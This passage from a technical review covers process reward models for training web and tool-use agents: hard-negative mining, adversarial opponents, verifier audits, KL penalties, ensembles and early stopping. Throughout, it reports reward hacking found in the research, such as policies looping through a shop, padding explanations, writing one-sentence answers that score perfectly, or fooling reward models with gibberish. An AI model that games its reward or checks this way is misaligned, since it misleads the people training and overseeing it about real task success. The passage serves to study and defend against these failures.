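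Implicit reward is, on average, positive for responses sampled from a PRM and negative for responses sampled from the reference. A policy that moved all the way from the reference to the DPO-trained PRM would therefore earn more implicit reward while its accuracy fell by about 19 points. Razin and colleagues found a wider gap between scoring and generating answers in a puzzle about finding routes through a network. Their implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce any valid routes. Verified outcome rewards would discourage a policy from copying such a model, as long as some of the policy's attempts still succeeded.

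## Can a step reward model be tested and hardened before the agent trains against it?

A trainer can look for errors in a process reward model (PRM) before the agent trains against it. Steps that the PRM wrongly scores as progress can become hard negatives in its training data. For a shopping agent, a tenth visit to the same product page is a hard negative, while a click on the shop's privacy policy is an easy one because almost any PRM already scores it low.

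### Editing good rollouts

The cheapest source of hard negatives is a successful rollout with one thing changed. In the kettle shop, a trainer could:

- repeat a click that has already worked
- swap the kettle for a similar one of the wrong size
- keep a search but have the agent ignore what it returned
- delete the purchase and have the agent report that the order went through

Each altered step forms a pair with the good step it replaced. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use the standard loss for pairs of complete responses, and the same formula works for steps:

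loss = −log σ(score of good step − score of deceptive step)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the PRM gives the good step a score of 1 and the deceptive step a score of 2. The difference is −1, σ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If the good step already leads by 4, the loss is only 0.02, and the pair changes the PRM about 40 times less. Easy negatives therefore change a trained PRM very little.

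A pairwise ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. A process reward model (PRM) can therefore rank every pair correctly and still give a positive score to an agent's tenth lap around the same loop. If the trainer sums the scores, the agent can still increase its reward by repeating the loop.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, used edits like these in Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of rollouts for testing judges of tool-using agents. About 70% of the rollouts are unedited attempts by various models, which supply natural mistakes. Some of the edits follow rules, such as dropping one of the user's constraints or retrying a failed call unchanged. For others, a language model changes only the agent's text in a high-scoring rollout, not the tool calls or their results.

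In a benchmark of 21 reward models and judge models, the best one picked the better rollout 70% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Judges often preferred agents that made needless tool calls, and they gave credit for a retry even when it repeated the failed call exactly. An agent could exploit either bias by adding steps. On rollouts longer than 32,000 tokens, several judges did worse than chance. The benchmark tests only judgments of whole rollouts, and no agent was trained against any of the judges.

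Edits can also leave traces, and a PRM may learn to detect the editing instead of the mistake. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this in mathematics by taking a later step from the same solution and placing it too early, so the step is genuine and relevant but wrong at that point. This would probably be less useful for web agents, because the button for a later step often isn't on the current page.

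### Hard negatives for a phone agent

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MagicGUI-RMS*, trained a step scorer for agents that operate phone apps, using about 39,000 correct actions and 34,000 incorrect ones. The easy incorrect actions were mismatches, such as an action taken under a different instruction. The moderate ones came from other agents that had misread the goal. The hard ones came from the researchers' own agent and looked plausible, but differed from the recorded correct action in type, location or text.

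| Scorer | Easy cases | Moderate cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 74.3% | 58.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training | 93.1% | 97.3% | 66.7% |

Each judgment is a yes or a no, and the untrained models did worse on hard cases than random guessing would. In apps absent from the training data, accuracy on hard cases rose from 29.2% to 63.0%, nearly as large a gain.

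Part of the scorer's training used reinforcement learning with unequal penalties. The scorer received 1 for a correct judgment, lost 0.5 for accepting a wrong action and lost 0.2 for rejecting a right one. Accepting an action therefore has the higher expected reward only if the chance that it is right is above about 56%, which is a fairly mild bias towards caution.

Over two rounds, the agent's share of correct steps rose from 74.1% to 78.6%. The agent learned by imitating actions that the scorer and a second judge had approved, not by maximising their scores, so the experiment does not test how reliable the scorer would remain under reinforcement learning.

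### Searching for what the PRM overrates

Edits cover only tricks someone thought of. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests three published mathematics PRMs under increasing pressure, and a trainer could run the same tests before relying on a PRM.

In the first tests, rewording a solution hardly changed its score. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted it lowered the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 0.85 on average, but the score from a Skywork process reward model of the same size by only 0.45.

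Next they used the PRM's gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On solutions not used in the search, these tokens raised a small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's score fell slightly.

Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems with a PRM as the only reward. The Qwen PRM had resisted the token search completely, but within 100 training steps it gave the policy a perfect score while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward passed 0.8 and accuracy never rose above about 4%. Because the policy was weak and the problems were hard, it had little accuracy to lose. These runs are therefore better evidence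 that reward can rise without a matching gain in skill than that training destroys skill.

The researchers also reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training came from phrasing. A trainer could run the same check on an agent by rewording its reasoning, leaving its clicks unchanged, and scoring the rollout again.

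For agents, the equivalent of the trial run is a short, disposable training run in a simulated shop with the PRM as the only reward. The highest-scoring rollouts that end without an order in the shop's database can serve as hard negatives, but the database doesn't show which step was deceptive, so someone still has to label the steps.

### Training an opponent

Bukharin and colleagues made the search automatic by training a second policy to fool the reward model. They had no verifier for open-ended answers, so they used another reward model to indicate which responses were probably bad:

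opponent's reward = target model's score − λ × second model's score

The opponent gets this reward only when the target model scores the response above an average ordinary one, and gets a much lower reward otherwise. With λ set between 8 and 12, the opponent gains most from responses that the second model rates very poorly.

People judged that the opponent fooled three leading reward models, with 27 to 340 billion parameters, in 79% to 100% of test cases. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Judge models recognised the bad responses less reliably than people did. For one reward model, Llama 405B counted only 24% of the attacks as successful, while people counted 83%.

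To harden a reward model, the researchers paired each deceptive response with a good ordinary one, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. The main benefit was that policies trained against the hardened models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, though their best performance was only slightly better. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the deceptive responses resembled one another. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

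All of this evidence is from single-turn text, where each example has one prompt, one response and one score. It includes no repeated pages, tool calls or step rewards.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies adversarial training to individual steps, but only in mathematics and science. A generator tries to corrupt a correct step. It receives 1 if the new step is wrong and the process reward model (PRM) accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives 1 for a right judgment and −1 for a wrong one. The two models take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier generators, so that it can still detect the errors it learned to catch earlier.

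They then trained Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems with different rewards:

| Training reward | MATH500 | JEEBench (harder, unfamiliar problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Correct final answers | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| A PRM trained on data from tree search | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| The adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% |

In a separate test, PRMs guided a solver's search. Averaged over five benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.0% with a PRM trained on a fixed set of hard negatives and 83.3% with the adversarial PRM. Gemma-3-27B scored 76.2% and 81.8%, respectively. Negatives that adapt to the PRM therefore seem to train it better than a fixed set does.

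The generator needs a reliable check that its step is wrong. Juneja and colleagues compared each step with a reference solution. A simulated shop could provide this check for an agent, but a live website could not. No published experiment appears to have trained a web or tool-use agent at length against a PRM hardened this way.

### An audit with a known true reward

A reward is hard to test when nobody can measure what it should have been. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can work out the correct reward. The model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an agent's tool call. Each call has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data contain credentials. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for the program to check them all and determine which features settled each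 decision.

The true reward is an F1 score for the features that the explanation cites, minus penalties for a wrong decision or excessive length. Suppose three features determined the decision and the explanation cites those three plus five others. Its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its F1 is about 0.55. The true reward is a process reward in the sense that it scores the reasons for a decision as well as the decision.

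The researchers then damaged this reward in seven ways, each modelled on a common shortcut:

- **Outcome only** checks that the explanation gives the right decision.
- **Sufficiency** checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision, however many extra ones appear.
- **Recall only** measures how much of a true reason the explanation covers, again without penalising extras.
- **Noise** randomly flips features between cited and not cited.
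- **Coarse categories** treats related features as the same.
- **Outdated rules** leaves out one of the access rules.
- **LLM judge** has Claude Haiku, instead of a fixed program, read off which features the explanation cites.

Before training, the researchers audited each verifier by having it score prepared explanations. Some were faithful, some were padded with every feature, and some cited only irrelevant features. The audit requires no policy model. It measures *selection error*, which is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. It also measures whether the verifier's scores are too high (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic) on average.

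In this first audit, the selection error was 50.4% for the outcome-only verifier, no better than chance, and 20.8% for the sufficiency verifier. The table uses a second audit, which the researchers ran on the rule sets from training after these training runs but before the replications. The policy had 4 billion parameters and started with a true reward of 0.731. Where there are two values, they come from two runs.

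| Training reward | Selection error | Average bias | Steps without signal, of 150 | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 20.9% | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 19.3% | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 45.3% | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% of features | 8.0% | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% of features | 19.2% | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
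| Coarse categories | 3.6% | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | 6.6% | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 9.0% | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

At the end of training in the first sufficiency run, the verifier gave a score of 0.940 on unfamiliar rules, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The explanations had become slightly shorter in words, so a trainer watching for longer outputs would have missed the padding.

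The outcome-only verifier failed in a different way. Almost every explanation gave the right decision, so the attempts in a group usually earned equal rewards, and 137 of 150 steps provided no learning signal.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm, and the policy trained with it ended level with the exact-reward runs. The researchers had informally expected hacking, and the judge scored the policy's explanations too generously at the start of training, but it had mostly ranked explanations correctly in the audit. This was a single run with one judge.

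Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic errors are worse than pessimistic ones. They estimate the damage as proportional to the selection error times the share of steps that produced any learning signal, and find that it grows 2.3 times as fast for optimistic verifiers. The final true rewards differ less. The sufficiency and 15% noise runs had similar selection errors and ended with similar true rewards, because fewer steps in the sufficiency runs produced a learning signal. For a trainer, the more practical difference is that optimistic errors are harder to notice. The noisy verifier gave low scores, which would prompt someone to investigate, while the optimistic one gave near-perfect scores.

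### What held up in replication

A repeat of the experiment used different software, two models of about 4 billion parameters each and several training settings. Sufficiency training reduced the true reward in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, but the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Changes to the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training did not explain the difference. Optimistic errors again did more damage per useful step, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.0 to 10.5.

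The padding persisted when the original models were tested on five real access policies. The padded explanations had a higher average F1 than any other model's, because citing nearly everything happened to score well there. Training on real policies had no measurable effect because the task was too easy.

The experiments cover only one kind of task and models of up to about 4 billion parameters. Each attempt is a short explanation, not a sequence of actions, so there are no loops to exploit. The method also needs prepared examples whose true ranking is known.

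That last requirement is manageable in a simulated shop. The three kettle routes, ranked from best to worst, are direct purchase, nine laps and a purchase, and ten laps with no purchase. Summed PRM scores of 3.1, 12.7 and 12 put two of the three pairs in the wrong order, a selection error of 67%. Delta gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which is one tie and an error of 17%. Clip gives 0.9, 0.1 and −1.0, which puts every pair in the right order. The PRM is the same in all three cases, so the audit should test the complete reward and not just the model's scores.

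### Tricks that nobody prepared for

A PRM can pass every prepared test and still have a weakness that the policy will find. In *ScalePRM*, the exploit depended on how the trainer used the scores. When the reward was 40% average step score and 60% a verdict on the solution, the policy wrote more and more steps. Under another rule without a step penalty, its solutions shrank to a single step. Hard negatives against padding would not have helped with the single-step solutions.

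An opponent searches more widely than a list of edits, but it still misses some flaws. Bukharin and colleagues' method misses any response that both reward models overrate. Juneja and colleagues' PRM kept accepting solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold, and they suspect that their generator was too weak to produce such errors. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking argues that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Juneja and colleagues' generator and PRM both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which may make shared blind spots more likely.

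A trainer can roughly gauge the risk from new tricks by leaving a whole family of tricks out of the PRM's training data. If the PRM trains on repeated clicks and wrong products but never on false reports of success, its accuracy on false reports is a fairer estimate of its accuracy on new tricks. The phone-agent experiment held back apps rather than kinds of mistake. Whatever the audit finds, the trainer still needs to watch verified outcomes once the real run begins, and perhaps retrain the PRM.

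### Unusual but valid steps

Hardening can also make a PRM too strict. *PRO-CUA* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, points out that rewards based on matching a recorded action may penalise valid alternatives. Hard negatives from recordings have the same problem. If a person found the kettle by searching, opening the "Kitchen" menu may be just as valid, but an agent's click on it fails the match and becomes a negative example, so the PRM learns to discourage that route.

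*PRO-CUA* instead uses a PRM to judge whether the action advances the task. This allows more than one route, but the PRM scores the action before its result is available, so a plausible click on a dead button may pass. Carrying out the disputed action in a simulator and checking whether the task is still achievable would be more reliable, but it would require extra rollouts.

The training pairs and the audit should also include valid but unusual steps, on the preferred side. Going back from a sold-out kettle's page should score above opening its reviews, and logging in should score above pressing a "Post" button that doesn't work for guests. Without such pairs, a PRM could do well on every hard negative by giving low scores to anything unfamiliar. If mistakes then lower a policy's reward more than progress raises it, the policy may score highest by attempting nothing. The one-sentence answers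 that the Qwen PRM rewarded are a warning of this risk.

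## How much do KL penalties, ensembles and early stopping help?

Even a hardened PRM has errors that a policy might find, so trainers also limit how hard the policy optimises against it. They can penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy (a KL penalty), score each step with several PRMs, or stop using step rewards before performance declines. At typical strengths, a KL penalty does almost nothing to stop the policy from looping, and extra PRMs help only if their errors differ. Early stopping has the best results so far with step rewards, but the trainer has to notice the decline in time.

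### The penalised objective

Wang and colleagues give the standard objective in their survey of reward hacking:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is usually the policy from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of moving away from it. With PPO, the training code usually subtracts the penalty from the reward for each response:

penalised reward = reward − β × log(policy's probability of the response / reference policy's probability of it)

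If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a response, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, so a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.023.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is most reliable by holding it near a reference policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that the reward model's training data often come from a policy other than the reference. The penalty also discourages moves away from the reference that are real improvements.

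### How the true reward rises and then falls

When DeepSeek wrote that PRMs lead to hacking, it cited *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes during training. To make the true reward computable, they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained policies against the proxies and tracked both the gold and proxy scores.

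The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting policy has a true reward of 0, and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The peak is where the slope is zero:

a − b − b × log d = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

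At its peak, the true reward is b × d. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.8, when d is 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). With larger reward models, a hardly changed and b shrank, so the peak was higher and occurred at a larger d. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

The formula also shows what a trainer loses by missing the peak. At k times the peak distance, the policy has k × (1 − log k) of the best true reward:

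| Distance from the starting policy | Share of the best true reward |
|---|---|
| Half the peak distance | 85% |
| The peak distance | 100% |
| Twice the peak distance | 61% |
| 2.72 times the peak distance | 0% |

Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for half the ideal time would therefore lose about 15% of the gain, and training for twice the ideal time would lose 39%.

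Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. The true reward at a given distance from the starting policy was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so it affected the true reward much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy's score at each distance, which made the proxy more misleading. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

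The researchers also used the curve to estimate the value of retraining the reward model. If the policy covers the distance d in n equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward is higher than in a single round by b × d × log n. At the distance where the true reward from a single round peaks, three rounds would give about 2.1 times as much. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which they did not test.

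The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. All of these curves describe rewards for whole responses, so a trainer cannot use them to predict when a policy will start exploiting a particular PRM.

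### What a loop costs

Suppose the kettle agent raises its probability of going back to the results from 0.1 to 0.9. The KL divergence for that decision is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76 nats

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a KL coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, the penalty for the new habit is less than 0.002 per decision, while each lap earns 1.2. GRPO rescales the rewards before subtracting the penalty, but this makes little difference. In the earlier group with three purchases and one looping rollout, the loop's advantage was 2 higher than a purchase's, and the total penalty for ten decisions to go back would be about 0.018.

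The penalty is so small because a loop changes very little about the policy. The agent can still write the same kind of reasoning and handle every other page as before. Gao and colleagues made the general point that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

A larger coefficient would also penalise useful changes. β would have to be about 0.68 to cancel the 1.2 per lap. Raising the probability of "add to cart" from 0.1 to 0.9 would then also incur a penalty of 1.2, which is more than the verifier's reward for the purchase.

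The same problem appears in whole rollouts. If the shop responds predictably, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each rollout a probability proportional to

reference policy's probability × exp(total reward / β)

Suppose the reference policy loops ten times in 0.1% of rollouts and buys directly in nearly all the rest. Looping earns 12 and buying directly earns 3.1, so with β at 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of looping over buying directly by exp(8.9), or about 7,300. That policy would loop about seven times as often as it bought directly. With β at 10, those odds rise only 2.4-fold, but the odds of buying directly over earning nothing also rise only 1.4-fold, so the agent would hardly learn to shop.

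DeepSeek also replaced R1's reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. If an agent had learned to loop before a replacement, looping would no longer add to the KL penalty afterwards, and unlearning it would add 1.76 nats of divergence per decision. These settings would offer little protection against a flawed PRM, although they suited R1-Zero, whose rewards came from fixed rules.

Other developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for long reasoning, leaves it out because the policy has to move far from the starting model anyway. Its rewards come from a rule that checks answers. Liu and colleagues also left the penalty out of iStar, which does use learned step rewards but retrains its PRM on every batch. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a coefficient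 of 0.0001 prevented this. But stable training does not rule out hacking. The same paper describes a policy that added empty tags to its answers to collect a reward for length.

A strong KL penalty can preserve bad behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training in which the checker accepted some hacked answers as well as correct ones. In one setting, training without a penalty made the hacked answers rarer. A penalty coefficient of 0.3 pulled the policy back to the starting model's mixture of hacked and correct answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

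No published experiment appears to vary the KL coefficient while an agent trains on step rewards. The closest evidence comes from Choudhury's AgentPRM, where the policy exploited the PRM in a long round despite a KL penalty.

### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble scores each response or step with several reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining them in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*:

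- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average score − λ × the variance of the scores

Averaging reduces the effect of one model's error without removing it. The other two rules are conservative, because they lower the reward when the models disagree. Here five PRMs score the kettle agent's tenth visit to the results page, which is worth nothing:

| Scores from the five PRMs | Average | Lowest | Average − standard deviation |
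|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Both conservative rules stop rewarding the visit when only one PRM is badly wrong (first row), but every rule rewards the loop when all five make a similar mistake (second row).

Taking the lowest score can also block good steps. If each of the five PRMs has an independent 5% chance of scoring a necessary login step too low, there is a 23% chance that at least one does.

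Coste and colleagues used a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement, and trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Under PPO, both conservative rules reduced but did not eliminate overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. A weak KL penalty may therefore be useful when another method has already removed most of the error.

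Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, particularly if they score every step of a long rollout. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained one model with three output layers and achieved a similar true reward to using three separate models.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues examined why reward models differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models per size. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time.

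Ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In one test, the largest reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries, and a separate, larger reward model compared each pick with the starting policy's summary. It rated the pick higher 90% of the time for ensembles with different pretraining, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them. Taking the lowest score, the most conservative rule, did worse overall, so the case for it is mixed.

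Some hacks earned high rewards from every member of the ensemble. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and included fewer numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. The researchers explain that disagreement between members is informative near their training data, but far from it, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

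This is a serious limitation when an agent loops. If five PRMs were all trained on human demonstrations in which nobody circles between two pages, they would probably all score the results page as progress based on its appearance. PRMs built on different language models and trained on different labels would be more likely to give different scores.

Pairwise training also causes a practical problem for ensembles, as Eisenstein and colleagues explain. Because it determines only the differences between a model's scores, one model's scores may all be lower than another's, and the lowest score would then always come from the same model. They solved this by adding a loss term that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

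The newer evidence on PRMs is limited:

- *EST-PRM* (2026) combined a PRM with a language-model critic by taking the lower score. It compared this with two other simple defences on existing mathematics solutions, and none was best overall. Filler steps raised one PRM's scores by more than 10% in 39% of cases and another's in only 2%, so PRMs do sometimes have different weaknesses.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) divides an action's score by a factor that grows with disagreement, instead of subtracting a penalty. A positive score stays positive after this division, so a loop could still pay.
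- Zhao and colleagues averaged three votes from one judge model in their video-editing experiments, and the policy exploited the average anyway. Repeated votes reduce random noise, but they keep whatever bias the judge has.

No published experiment appears to have trained a web or tool-use agent against several independently trained PRMs.

### Turning the step rewards off in time

A trainer can end the run early, or turn off the step rewards and continue with outcome rewards. Zhao and colleagues tested the second option by phasing out their video-editing agent's step rewards between updates 20 and 30. DeepSeek similarly limited preference rewards to R1's last 400 training steps.

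| After 50 updates | Outcomes only | Constant step rewards | Step rewards off by update 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all tasks | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Turns per task | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per task | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts that ran into a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With constant step rewards, the agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. Its final score on shot selection was 0.482, below the untrained model's 0.657. Turning off the step rewards prevented most of this, and the agent kept some useful habits it had learned early on, such as looking at more of the footage.

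On a new task, a trainer would need a trial run at constant weight or a reliable warning sign to know when to start reducing the weight. The researchers also compared only final models, so it is unclear how the constant-weight policy would have scored if they had stopped that run at update 30.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* tests early stopping in mathematics. The policies were trained using worst-step credit and a PRM that had learned from human step labels. When a policy began to hack the PRM, the evaluation used the last checkpoint before the hacking started. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks, with a dash where hacking began too soon to leave a usable checkpoint.

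| Policy | Verified answers only | PRM only, stopped before hacking | PRM + 10% verified answers, stopped before hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | – | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | – | – |

The smallest policy benefited from one PRM for several hundred steps before hacking it. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy hacked the same PRM in fewer than 50 steps, so there were no gains for early stopping to preserve. Neither Math policy hacked a second PRM, trained without step labels, at any point during training. The usable period therefore depends on both the PRM and the policy, and a step limit that worked in one run may be far too late in another.

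### What to watch and when to stop

The step reward is no use as a warning, because it usually keeps rising. A trainer can watch several other measures:

| Measure | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success on held-out tasks | Falls while step rewards rise | Loops that end in a purchase |
| Steps per successful task | Rises without more successes | Hacks that shorten the attempt |
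| Repeated actions or pages | Rises | Repeats in different words |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | Jumps suddenly | Loops, which change few decisions |

Verified success matters most, but it doesn't measure wasted steps. In the kettle shop, it would stay at 100% if every attempt visited the results page and a product page nine times each before adding the kettle to the cart and buying it. Each purchase would then take 20 steps instead of 4. But more steps aren't always bad. Zhao and colleagues' best policy made nearly twice as many tool calls as the one trained on outcomes alone. In mathematics, shorter responses can be the warning sign. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes hacking that began with a sudden jump in the reward and the KL divergence and a drop in response length.

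The trainer also has to distinguish a decline in success from noise. With 100 held-out tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a single 3-point drop could easily be noise. It is reasonable to stop training after two consecutive checks show a clear drop in success while step rewards are still rising, and then return to the best earlier checkpoint. Step counts and repeated actions need no verifier, so the training code can check them on every batch. If they change sharply, the trainer can run the slower test of verified success immediately.

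An automatic detector could replace these checks. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) flags responses whose representation inside the reward model is unusually far from those of the starting policy's responses. Stopping training when this detector signalled hacking gave better results than using a standard reward model with a KL penalty. The reward model scored whole responses, and a looping agent might go undetected if each of its steps looks ordinary.

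Stopping early has a drawback when different kinds of task peak at different times. At the end of Zhao and colleagues' constant-weight run, the step rewards still gave a net benefit on the longest kind of editing, but not on the other three kinds. A trainer could turn off the step rewards separately for each kind of task, but would then need enough held-out tasks of each kind to detect the decline.

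## Does the case against neural process rewards in mathematics hold for web and tool-use agents?

The case holds only partly for web and tool-use agents. Writing about reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, DeepSeek objected that steps are hard to define, that their correctness is hard to judge, that policies hack the scores, and that retraining a PRM takes too many resources. For agents, steps are easier to define, and retraining takes few resources compared with the rollouts. But judging a step is still difficult, and hacking is at least as great a danger. DeepSeek also relied on programs that could check most final answers exactly and with little computation, though it did not list this as a reason. Many web tasks have no such check, so leaving out the PRM does not remove learned rewards from training.

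### Defining a step

PURE's policy merged its steps by leaving out blank lines. An agent cannot merge two page loads by changing its formatting, because its step ends when it sends an action to the environment and gets something back.

The trainer still decides how much one step may contain. The web agent in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) can send several tool calls in one response, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from the AI company MiniMax, counts each complete response as one action, even if it contains reasoning, a tool call and a message to another agent, so a PRM would have to give the whole response a single score.

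Clear boundaries between actions do not supply subgoals. *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built subgoals for search agents by breaking each question into the single facts needed to reach the answer. This required the correct answer and at least one successful attempt for every question. The paper notes that the approach does not suit open-ended tasks, where progress is harder to divide. Choosing a good present for someone, for example, has no obvious milestones.

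### Judging a step

A web environment at least shows what an action did. Yang, Wu and colleagues' software compares the page before and after each action and sends the agent messages showing whether a new page loaded, the typed text matched or a scroll failed. Without these messages, success fell by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on three benchmarks. But the messages don't show whether an action was useful, since a click can open the intended page without helping the agent complete its task.

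Whether a step helped depends on what would have happened without it, and Zhang proves that a log of attempts cannot always settle this. Suppose an agent reloads the shop's page before paying in half of its attempts, for a reason missing from the log, and every attempt succeeds. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The attempts with a reload would have failed without it, and a reload would have done no harm in the others. Reloading then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points.
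- The reloads were unnecessary, and a reload would have emptied the cart in the other attempts. Reloading then lowers the success rate by 50 points.

The log is identical in both cases, so a PRM trained on it cannot learn whether reloading helps or hurts. A trainer could find out by restoring the state before the step and trying both actions, but this is rarely possible on a live site. It is easier in mathematics, because the text so far is nearly the whole state and the trainer can sample as many continuations from it as needed. DeepSeek's second objection therefore applies more strongly to agents on live websites than to mathematics.

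KnowGPO gives a judge model the easier task of deciding which of the listed facts each new search result establishes. The reward for a step is the number of facts established for the first time. Each fact earns credit only once, so repeating a search earns nothing, but the agent is still rewarded when the judge wrongly decides that a result establishes a new fact.

### The cost of retraining

Agent rollouts are slow, taking anywhere from seconds to hours according to *Forge*, MiniMax's account of its training system. In KnowGPO, each round of training took 2,574 seconds to generate rollouts and 893 seconds to compute probabilities and update the policy. The judge's checks took 356 seconds and ran while the next rollouts were being generated.

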